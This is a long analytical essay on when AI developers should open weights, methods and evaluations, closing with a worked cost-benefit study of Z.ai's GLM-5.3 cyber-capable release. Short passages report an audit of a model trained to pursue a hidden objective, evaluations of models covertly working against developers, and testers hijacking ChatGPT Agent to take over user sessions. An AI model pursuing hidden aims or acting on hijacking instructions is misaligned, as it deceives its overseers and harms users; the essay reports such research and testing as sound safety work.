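*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which four teams tried to find the hidden aim a model had been trained to pursue. The three teams with the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. The experiment shows that such an audit can succeed without the weights being public. It doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the successful teams had both.

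Outsiders can find other flaws without the weights or training data. In 2025, US government testers at CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. At first the flaws seemed useless to an attacker. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers then combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent and could take over the user's session in about half of their attempts. Early access had helped them understand how the product worked.

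Public weights are most useful for studying a model's internals and for letting others repeat the work. They are less useful for studying problems that appear first in the strongest closed models, because open-weight models take months to catch up.

### Openness without weights or code

Developers can also publish their safety methods, what their models can do, and their goals and rules. None of these necessarily requires them to release weights or code.

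Bostrom strongly favours openness about safety methods. Every developer can use a good method, and outsiders can improve it or find its weaknesses. The main risk is that a safety method may also help people build stronger AI. For example, Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, will analyse OpenAI's models during training to align them and to debug the training, and will publish what it discovers. Developers might use the same tool to find out why training produced a deceptive model and why it produced a weak one. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing a safety test and its results while holding back details that mainly help with training.

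Bostrom gives a mixed verdict on openness about capabilities, since it helps people prepare but may make a race more dangerous. It would also help a government see when to take over a leading project. He isn't sure whether that would be good, since it depends on who would otherwise control the AI.

The public now sees only part of what the leading companies have built. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than the ones they sold. METR had already given some details about Anthropic's unreleased Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses Model 2 but covers models only up to 15 July, before Models 3 and 4 were finished. Anyone judging Anthropic's progress by its products would have been months out of date.

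Anthropic had also reported that progress sped up by 1.7 times, and METR raised this estimate to 1.9 by including newer, unreleased models. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research, though with great uncertainty. The public learned this without access to the models' weights.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that explaining the speedup was commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a reasonable worry. Everybody benefits from knowing how fast a company is progressing, but a full explanation of why would partly be a set of instructions for competitors. However,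 a company that simply wanted to protect its lead would probably give the same answer, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction each motive explains.

Openness about goals and governance, which Bostrom generally welcomes, can also build trust, so that rivals feel less pressure to cut corners. The main risk is that a company will gain this trust with promises it doesn't keep. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Researchers said the programme the company announced in November fell far short of that. Publishing a promise lets outsiders notice if a company breaks it, but doesn't make the company keep it.

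### Evaluators inside the laboratories

A developer can show sensitive material to a few outsiders and let them publish their conclusions. Bostrom suggested a similar arrangement in a note, in which a neutral third party would monitor progress at several organisations and help them coordinate. METR tried part of this in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the access included the models' raw chains of thought, which are the reasoning they write out before they answer. METR could therefore examine models from four rivals without any of them having to show its work to the others.

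Since October, six METR employees have had company computers, office space and access to internal tools at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators, with only METR in the highest. SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives the grounds on which OpenAI may withhold information.

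| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims about whether models covertly work against their developer |
| Contact with staff | Staff can share most information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material that is technically infeasible to provide, a security risk or intellectual property |
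| Control over publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has its own proof. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo could not report it on the engineer's word alone. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

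Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The assessors will still see much more than the public. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models among the things OpenAI may show them.

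Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike banks, which can't choose their regulators, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its reviews, but it accepts access and free use of models from the companies it examines. An evaluator that needs continued access has some reason to soften its criticism.

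METR has nevertheless published unwelcome findings. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An older agreement let Anthropic veto the review, but Anthropic neither did so nor redacted anything. Even an unused veto does harm, because if no review appears, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluator found nothing or the company blocked its findings.

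### What the law requires

The law can require disclosures that a company would not choose to make. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Most of the detailed documentation goes to officials, and the public gets a summary of the training content.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They can redact trade secrets if they describe and justify the redactions. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Officials should therefore learn something about unreleased models, but the public may learn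 nothing about them until they are released.

A law that requires developers to publish their rules doesn't guarantee that the rules are strict. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anyone can make this criticism because the framework is public, but the law lets the developer decide most of what the framework contains.

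### Choosing the narrowest disclosure

Paris and Rismani would judge openness by whether it has the effect it is meant to have. That depends on who the release is for and whether people who find a problem can report it to someone who will act on it. An analyst can therefore start with the intended benefit and look for the narrowest disclosure that provides it.

| Benefit wanted | Narrowest disclosure likely to provide it | What is lost if the developer controls access |
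|---|---|---|
| Warning of new dangers | Test results, including those for unreleased models | The developer can delay or leave out bad results |
| A check on a safety claim | Internal records, shown to an evaluator who can publish | The public has to trust the evaluator, and the developer may limit the questions |
| Research on how models work | Weights for selected researchers, or public weights of a weaker model | Selected researchers may be the only ones able to repeat the work |
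| Keeping a company to its promises | Published rules and incident reports | Outsiders learn only about the failures that the company reports |
| Use and study without permission | Public weights | Everything, since the benefit is independence from the developer |

If the developer of the flaw-finding model from the earlier sections wanted reassurance about safety, it could give an evaluator the model's training records. Publishing the weights would let many more people examine the model, but they would not have those records.

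A few people with full internal access can be about as likely to find a flaw as many people with less access. Suppose each of 20 evaluators with full internal access has a 10% chance of finding a certain flaw, and each of 1,000 outsiders with only the weights has a 0.2% chance. If everyone works independently, the chance that at least one person finds it is 88% for the evaluators and 86% for the outsiders. But if there is a one-in-three chance that the flaw lies outside what the developer lets the evaluators examine, their chance falls to 59%, and adding more evaluators under the same terms could not raise it above 67%.

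These figures are invented, but they show why the terms of access can matter more than the number of evaluators. A developer that chooses the evaluators and the questions may unintentionally leave out what it has overlooked. Letting evaluators change the questions would help, as would having someone other than the developer choose some of them.

People also disagree about who should receive the information. Bostrom notes that some would prefer to inform only a small group of experts and officials, because they fear a wide public debate would produce more conflict than understanding. Others think AI matters too much to leave to programmers, chief executives and government insiders. Confidential reports to a regulator may be enough to get a dangerous system fixed, but not if the public is supposed to help decide whether a company should build the system at all.

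## When to be open, and what cannot be undone

Bostrom's main worry about publishing methods is that the front-runner loses its lead just when it needs time to make an extremely capable system safe. If that stage is still far off, the worry may not apply to what a laboratory publishes today.

### Two durations

Bostrom compares the time until the control problem becomes critical with the time the information would take to spread if nobody published it. If the critical stage is further away, rivals will have the information by then anyway, so publishing it now reduces the leader's lead only slightly.

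Suppose rivals would need three years to discover a training method for themselves. If the critical stage of AI development is 10 years away, they will have had the method for seven years by then, even if its inventor keeps it secret. If the critical stage is 18 months away, the inventor could still be the only one using the method when that stage begins and for 18 months afterwards, an advantage that publishing would give up.

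The case for secrecy is weaker for weights, since an open-weight model of similar ability tends to follow within months, and stronger for a method that rivals can't work out from the finished product.

One objection to Bostrom's argument is that rivals build on what they receive. Suppose a method makes its users progress 25% faster. Rivals who get it three years before they would have found it themselves make nine extra months of progress in that time. If they keep all of that gain, the lead is nine months shorter at the critical stage, even if that stage is 10 years away. If they get the method only 18 months before the critical stage, they gain just four and a half months. Early publication would then shorten the lead more than late publication.

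The answer depends on how fast such advantages wear off. If half of any extra progress disappears each year because developers learn from one another, nearly three months of it are left after 18 months, but only about a day after 10 years. By Epoch AI's measure, open-weight models have stayed only a few months behind closed ones since 2023, despite many advances on both sides, which suggests that advantages do wear off. This evidence is indirect because it concerns finished models, not methods, but it supports Bostrom's argument as long as the critical stage is distant.

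### How near the critical stage is

Transformative AI is AI that could change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody can directly measure how far away it is. The best available sign is how much AI contributes to AI research, because AI that speeds up its own development makes transformative AI arrive sooner.

METR roughly estimates that AI's help already accounts for most of the 1.9-fold speedup at Anthropic. In his commentary on the finding, Zvi Mowshowitz named 2027 as a possible year for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human help.

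Company leaders expect AI progress to speed up. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that progress would probably feel "quite a bit faster from here", according to NDTV Profit's *Meta AI*. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, expects models to become skilled enough at hacking, and soon at biology, to do real harm. Both men work for companies that sell AI, but at least one independent forecast, Ryan Greenblatt's, predicted slower progress than occurred.

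We can't predict from this when transformative AI will arrive, because a company can double its pace and still run into a problem that takes years to solve.

Acceleration can also change how the two durations compare. A stage that was three years away at the old pace is about 19 months away at 1.9 times that pace. If rivals have equally good AI, they will also discover a secret method sooner, and the comparison stays roughly the same. But if the leader keeps its best research AI to itself, it will reach the critical stage sooner while rivals continue at the old pace. Publishing a method that rivals would need two years to find would then reduce the leader's lead, although it would have had almost no effect on the lead at the old pace.

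An analyst should calculate with the whole range of possible dates for the critical stage, because the average can hide a loss from publishing a method. Suppose the stage has a 30% chance of arriving in 18 months, a 40% chance of arriving in four years and a 30% chance of arriving in 10. The average is about five years. If rivals would find the method themselves in three years, a calculation using only the average shows no loss from publishing it now. But if the stage arrives in 18 months, the leader gives up 18 months of exclusive use during that stage by publishing. Since this has a 30% chance of happening, the expected loss is 5.4 months.

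A laboratory can also tie its policy to events. For example, it could publish its methods until outside evaluators find that AI has doubled the pace of its research, then review each method separately. METR estimates that Anthropic has almost reached that point.

### Starting open and closing later

The timing argument supports publishing freely now and stopping when the critical stage is near. Bostrom thinks that even people who oppose openness in the late stages may favour it in the early ones, when its drawbacks are smaller. But he also thinks this plan weakens one of the reasons for openness, which is to assure rivals that they will share in the benefits of advanced AI even if they lose the race. That assurance gives them less reason to put speed before safety. If they know that the developer can close at the critical moment, its present openness assures them of very little.

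We can use the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman to estimate how much doubt weakens a promise to share. Suppose a promise that the teams fully believed would lower the enmity between them from 1 to 0.5, and so raise the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.6. If the teams see only a one-in-five chance that the winner will keep the promise, enmity falls only to 0.9 and safety rises only to 0.33.

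A developer could instead promise to share the proceeds and keep the technology closed. Bostrom mentions cross-holdings of stock, which give each company a stake in the others' success. A rival would still own its shares after the developer stopped publishing.

The plan could also fail because the developer can't stop being open. Openness may become a norm among its researchers, or the developer may have made commitments that are hard to break. Bostrom thinks such lock-in would make the final race closer, which is bad for safety, but would also make the promise to share more believable, which is good for safety. A developer has to choose between these, because people will trust its promise less if it can still close.

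So far, companies have been fairly free to change course on openness. Meta championed open models for years with its Llama series, but in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, which The Decoder describes as its first AI model without open weights. Quartz reported that Meta hoped to open future versions. In October it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) calls the strongest American open model "by quite some margin". But in the same week Meta launched its new frontier model, Muse Wonder, as a closed product. OpenAI has also moved in both directions. It began with a promise of openness, withheld the details of GPT-4 in 2023 and published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025.

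A company can therefore reverse its policy, but it can't take back the models it has already released. Anyone who downloaded a Llama model still has it. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that withdrawing published weights would have no practical effect, because copies would remain online. Krakovna warned of a more extreme case in 2016. If somebody released all the code needed to run an AI with human-level general ability, she wrote, it would be hard to shut the program down or stop it from copying itself across the internet.

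Bostrom points out in a note that if a developer can go from closed to open more easily than the reverse, starting open gives up the chance to decide later. Staying closed also causes permanent losses. A hospital that could have used a model this year can't recover the year's benefit, and outsiders may miss the chance to find a flaw before the developer builds a successor on the same design. But these losses stop growing once the developer publishes, whereas the developer can't stop the harm from a dangerous release. Newer models soon make an old one uncompetitive, but the information it can give an attacker about pathogens stays just as useful.

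### China's attempt to keep both options

The Chinese government wants the benefits of open models and the power to stop them. In the summer, officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. The limits might cover only future models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. In July Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a speech that also called for security and controllability. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against noticing only the encouragement, and judged that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

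The export licences that China proposed in October are still a draft. Until the final rule arrives, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, a requirement that took effect immediately. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the export list, and thinks the government is collecting data to improve its final decision. DeepSeek and MiniMax soon registered to release models openly, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The commerce ministry has promised automatic licences for open-source development, as Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), however, it was still unsettled on 20 November which technologies the controls would cover and which activities companies had to register.

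In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reads the proposal as the government making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now. It could cut off only models that Chinese developers have not yet published. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and controlling that technology would achieve very little anyway.

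Developers changed course before the rule was final. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' offensive hacking skills. The draft rule may not be the reason in every case, since Alibaba had already kept a top model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons. Removing a dangerous skill is a useful alternative to withholding a whole model, although someone with enough data and chips might be able to train the skill back in. A developer has to remove the skill before publishing the weights, because afterwards it can change only its own copy.

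### What waiting is worth

Because a developer can't take weights back, it may gain by waiting until it knows more. Suppose a release has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it is worth 10 units to the world, and a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it costs 50. Releasing now is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

Now suppose that a test costing 1 unit, including the cost of the delay, would reveal whether the model is dangerous. The developer would release the safe model and withhold the dangerous one, so testing first is worth

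0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 1 = 8.

The test doubles the value of the decision even though it will probably find nothing. It would be worth running at any price below 5. A test that caught only 60% of dangerous models would still raise the value from 4 to 6. But these gains depend on the developer being willing to act on the result. If the developer would publish whatever the test found, the test would lower the value to 3.

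The gain shrinks if a rival might release an equal model during the test. If the rival releases it untested, the world gets the same gamble, worth 4 on average, and the developer has spent 1 unit for nothing.

| Chance that the rival releases meanwhile | Value of testing first | Gain over releasing now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 4 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 4 | 0 |
| 100% | 3 | −1 |

These figures assume that the rival's release does all the good and harm that the developer's own would have done. If the rival publishes only towards the end of the test, waiting still prevents some harm. If the developer keeps its test result secret, the result can stop only its own release. Sharing the result with the rival might persuade the rival to hold back too.

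The table also supports keeping tests short when rivals are close. A two-week delay, like the one before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, leaves a rival much less time to publish first than a six-month delay.

### Release in stages

A staged release is a practical way to get this information. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists it among ways to reduce risk, along with independent audits and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The developer of the flaw-finding model could proceed as follows.

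1. Its own staff and outside evaluators test the model, including a copy whose refusals they have removed.
2. Twenty vetted security teams use it through a hosted service.
3. The public uses the hosted service, with filters and monitoring.
4. The developer publishes the weights.

The developer can stop or go back at any point before it releases the weights publicly. Each stage can also reveal something the previous one could not. Evaluators may discover that the model can attack hospital software, the vetted teams will learn how long the repairs take, and public use will show what people try to do with the model. The vetted teams should not receive the weights if a hosted service is enough for their work, because a single leak would have the same effect as a public release.

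Releasing a model in stages also reduces the loss from waiting, because people get some of the benefits in the meantime. If the 1 unit lost to the test consists entirely of delayed benefits, and hosted access provides 60% of those, the loss falls to 0.4 units. Defenders also get time to repair their systems before attackers have the weights.

Three months without incident in the public stage is weak evidence that the weights are safe to publish, because use of a hosted model behind filters doesn't show what an attacker will do with an unfiltered copy. The tests in the first stage have to assess that risk.

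A staged release can also turn into an ordinary launch with a longer schedule, because after months of preparation customers expect the weights and staff want to finish. Barrett and colleagues recommend setting limits on acceptable risk, checking them before each major decision to proceed, and recording the reasons for each decision. The developer should set those limits before the first stage begins, when it has less to lose by stopping.

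### When the most optimistic developer decides

Even if a careful developer waits and tests, a dangerous release may still happen, because another developer may judge the same danger differently. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse situations in which any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody. Even if they all want only the common good, each can misjudge the value of the step. The step will be taken if just one of them thinks it worthwhile, so the outcome depends on the judgement of whoever is most optimistic about it.

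Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all four kept it secret. The staff of the magazine *The Progressive* then pieced the mechanism together and published it, because they believed that secrecy let a small elite control nuclear policy. Bostrom and his co-authors think it may be too soon to say whether this did more harm than good. They are more confident that Thomas Austin did harm when he released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

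In their model, each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the typical error (the standard deviation) is 1 and a release is really worth −1. Each developer then has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking that the release would do good. If *N* developers judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is

1 − 0.84<sup>*N*</sup>,

which is 50% with four developers and 82% with ten. The formula is the same as the earlier one for careless developers, but here every developer is conscientious.

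Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. The simplest is for the developers to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may settle the matter if one of them has seen a test result that the others have not. But some evidence is too dangerous to share, and people who have read the same evidence can still disagree.

Developers can also correct their own judgement. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) begins with a similar problem, the winner's curse. The winner of an auction may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Sensible bidders therefore bid less than their own estimate. In the same way, a developer can ask what a release would be worth if everyone else who could make it had decided against it. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the only person able to act should do so whenever they estimate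 the value to be above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 if one other person could also act, and to 1 if three others could.

The third remedy is for each developer to go along with the group even if it still disagrees. Developers could follow an existing law or hold a vote. With five developers and a release worth −1, there is a 58% chance that at least one thinks the release is good, but only about a 3% chance that a majority does. If a vote is impossible, each developer could choose to release only if it expects most of the others would approve.

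National laws solve only part of the problem, because if each country decides for its own developers, the most permissive country decides for the world. Letting anyone veto a release creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person then decides. On the same assumptions, a committee of seven in which any member can block a release would reject one whose true value is +1 about 70% of the time. A committee that requires a majority would make far fewer mistakes in both directions.

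The main objection, which Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge, is that dissenters who ignored their contemporaries have often brought about progress. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that dissent may have done good in the past because other pressures held back too much of it.

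*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that people who act alone still risk prison, lawsuits or losing their funding, so a general rule of conformity would slow progress further. The essay accepts that sharing weapons technology needs particular caution, but says opponents of an action should point to specific harms. This is a good objection to a general rule, but it has less force against a rule for weights that may contain dangerous knowledge, because the specific harms are known and nobody can undo the release. A commenter suggests that people should form their opinions independently but act together, which would keep much of the benefit of dissent.

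The model also assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good, but competing companies are not. A developer that publishes alone may have understood the danger and expected to profit anyway. A vote among the leading developers wouldn't be impartial, since most of them sell closed models and would gain by blocking an open rival. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone the decision affects. For the release of a powerful model, that could be most of the world, so in practice somebody would have to represent them.

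## A judgement worked through: the release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws had grown faster than expected. It gave selected security partners access first and promised to publish the weights in about two weeks, after safety tests. Z.ai says it published them on 28 August, but *GLM-5.3*, a review by the Italian technology company noze, gives the date as 25 August.

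Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote Gabriel Wagner of the safety organisation Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying open weights. The release is also a good test of how the factors combine, because GLM-5.3 closely resembles the imaginary flaw-finder of the earlier sections. GLM-5.3 was better at building attacks than any model people could download, but not as good as the best closed models.

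### What Z.ai announced

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on GLM-5.2's base model and changed only the post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and software rewards it for succeeding. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company deliberately added tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them also more than doubled, which the company had not intended. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* gives these results.

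| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws and confirming them | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a working attack | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed, of 869, on the longer time budget | 130 | 39 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 came top in the first row, which made headlines, but its lead over Mythos 5 is about 11 tasks out of 1,507 and could easily be chance. The other two rows matter more to an attacker, and in those GLM-5.3 was far ahead of the open models and well behind the closed ones.

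ExploitBench scores include credit for steps towards a working attack, so a score of 54.4% doesn't mean that the model built one in more than half of the cases. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in Z.ai's table, yet in the British and American institutes' July test it could not run code of its choice on any of the 41 flaws. noze points out that Z.ai adjusted the time budgets for how fast each model produces text, so "six hours" is not six hours on a clock. It also points out that Z.ai took the closed models' ExploitGym results from elsewhere.

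The more than 2,400 flaws mentioned earlier came from a trial that Z.ai and Chinese security teams ran on real software. MyBigPlunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* gives the exact count as 2,436, in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai had disclosed 53 by the day of the announcement and was still notifying the affected projects about the rest.

Z.ai released the weights under the permissive MIT licence with one added condition, a security review for hosting businesses with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue. noze adds that Z.ai alone decides what the review covers, and that companies which only build the model into a product are exempt. The condition may give Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud companies, but it does nothing to stop a ransomware gang, which would ignore the licence.

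### Three options

On 14 August, Z.ai could have published the weights at once, waited two weeks, as it did, or kept them closed. It would have sold access through its own service in all three cases, so an analyst should count only the effects that publishing the weights adds to those of the service.

That excludes several benefits people tend to credit to the release. On a general index, GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task, compared with $2.34 for Claude Opus 5, which scored three points higher. But customers could get that saving from Z.ai's service before the weights were out. The same is true of every repair the vetted partners made and of OpenVuln, a code-scanning service that Z.ai launched on the same day, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

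The estimates below are in points, an arbitrary unit of good or harm to the world. The values are all invented to show how the factors combine, and anyone with better information should replace them.

**What would spread anyway.** Closed models had been able to build complete attacks by themselves since April. AISI had estimated that open models trailed closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months, so an open model that could do the same could be expected between August and November even without Z.ai. But that estimate covers the time to the first open model, which was Z.ai's own, and the second might take longer. A fair guess on 14 August was that publishing would bring open availability forward by three months, with a range of one to six months and medium confidence.

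**Attackers and defenders.** The model's refusals would not protect anyone for long. NIST (2026), the American standards institute that houses CAISI, had given this warning about open-weight models in July. It is much less certain how many attackers would benefit. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most cybercrime isn't limited by any single task, but that agents running on criminals' own machines could help with many tasks at once. If he is right, a test of how well a model writes exploits understates the harm. An attacker with the weights might also rediscover some of the 2,383 flaws that Z.ai had found but not yet disclosed. The estimate is 3.5 points of harm a month, with a range of 1 to 10 and low confidence.

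Defenders gain less than the launch suggested, because those with vetted access already had the model. The weights help defenders who can't pass the vetting or can't send their data to a Chinese company. This benefit is worth an estimated 2 points a month, again with low confidence.

**Speed and the lead.** Like the flaw-finder, GLM-5.3 was weaker than the leading closed models, so its weights could do little to speed up frontier development or help the front-runner's nearest rivals. The effect on speed therefore scores zero. A small deduction of 0.2 covers the chance that a strong open model makes leaders more reluctant to pause.

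Releasing the weights gives companies the independence described earlier, and competition among hosts may lower the price of using the model, though few people could run their own copy. These gains are worth 3 points a month, with medium confidence.

**Outside checks.** Researchers can study the weights and repeat each other's work. This counts for half a point because they could run many of the same tests through the hosted service.

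**What cannot be undone.** The model card reports scores for coding, office work and hacking, among other things, but none for whether the model can help somebody make a biological weapon. Assuming a 1% chance of a grave, undiscovered danger that would subtract 100 points a month, this factor lowers the total by 1 point a month, with very low confidence.

| Factor | Points a month | Range | Confidence |
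|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by attackers | −3.5 | −10 to −1 | Low |
| Help to defenders | +2 | +0.5 to +4 | Low |
| Speed of AI progress | 0 | −0.2 to +0.2 | High that it is small |
| The front-runner's lead | −0.2 | −1 to 0 | Medium |
| Users' gains and independence | +3 | +1 to +5 | Medium |
| Outside checks | +0.5 | 0 to +1 | Medium |
| A grave danger nobody has found | −1 | −10 to 0 | Very low |

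The total is 0.8 points a month. Over three months, publishing at once therefore scores 2.4 points, compared with zero for keeping the weights closed.

Waiting two weeks shortens the three months to two and a half. If repairs during the wait reduce the harm attackers do by 10%, and tests would catch half of any grave dangers, the monthly total rises to 1.65 points and the release is worth about 4.1 points over the two and a half months.

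### What the verdict depends on

The case for waiting over publishing at once is fairly robust. On these figures, the two-week wait is worthwhile even if it prevents only 4% of the later harm. Publishing at once would be better if attackers did less than 1.2 points of harm a month, which is close to the bottom of the range. It would be about as good as waiting if a rival were only a month from publishing an equal model, because two weeks would then be half of the time in which the release makes any difference.

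The case for publishing after two weeks over keeping the weights closed is much weaker. Three factors can reverse it without leaving their ranges:

- harm by attackers, if it exceeds 5.3 points a month instead of 3.5
- the undiscovered danger, if it exceeds 4.3 points instead of 1
- users' gains, if they are below 1.35 points instead of 3

No other factor can do so alone. Defenders' gains would have to fall below 0.35 points, and the effect on the lead would have to be nine times as large. As long as the advance is longer than the wait, its length doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies the good and the harm equally.

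Testing one factor at a time makes a verdict look more robust than it is. If attackers do 4.5 points of harm and users gain 2 points, keeping the weights closed is better, even though neither figure would reverse the verdict on its own.

Another problem with the estimate of attackers' harm is its lopsided range, which runs from 2.5 points below the best guess to 6.5 points above it. With a 50% chance of 3.5 points, a 25% chance of 1 and a 25% chance of 10, the average is 4.5, and an analyst comparing expected values should use that average rather than the best guess. The table shows how this affects the three options and a fourth, a six-week wait in which repairs continue at the same pace and so prevent 30% of attackers' harm.

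| Option | Harm of 3.5 a month | Harm of 4.5 | Harm of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 2.4 | −0.6 | −5.1 |
| Publish after two weeks | 4.1 | 1.9 | −1.5 |
| Publish after six weeks | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Keep the weights closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So Z.ai was right on 14 August not to publish at once. Two weeks was a defensible wait but probably a little short, given how much about the attackers was unknown. As the danger rises, waiting longer becomes the best choice before keeping the weights closed does, because repairs continue in the meantime. But if the projects that Z.ai notified had fixed nothing by October, the extra month would have made very little difference.

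The calculation also treats harm to a hospital and convenience for a software company as exchangeable at a fixed rate. Someone who thinks harming people is worse than failing to help them would set the attackers' figure higher and might keep the weights closed on the same evidence.

### What was learned later

Several groups tested GLM-5.3 after its weights were released. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests it built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, the closed model of April, a difference that could be chance. In a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of cases, while GLM-5.2 had never succeeded. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), Japan's AI Safety Institute confirmed on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing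 attack code. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox, described earlier, are consistent with these results.

Other findings are less alarming. GLM-5.3 completed only three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a similar test. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that another closed model completed 12 of 12. None of these tests measured attacks on real victims.

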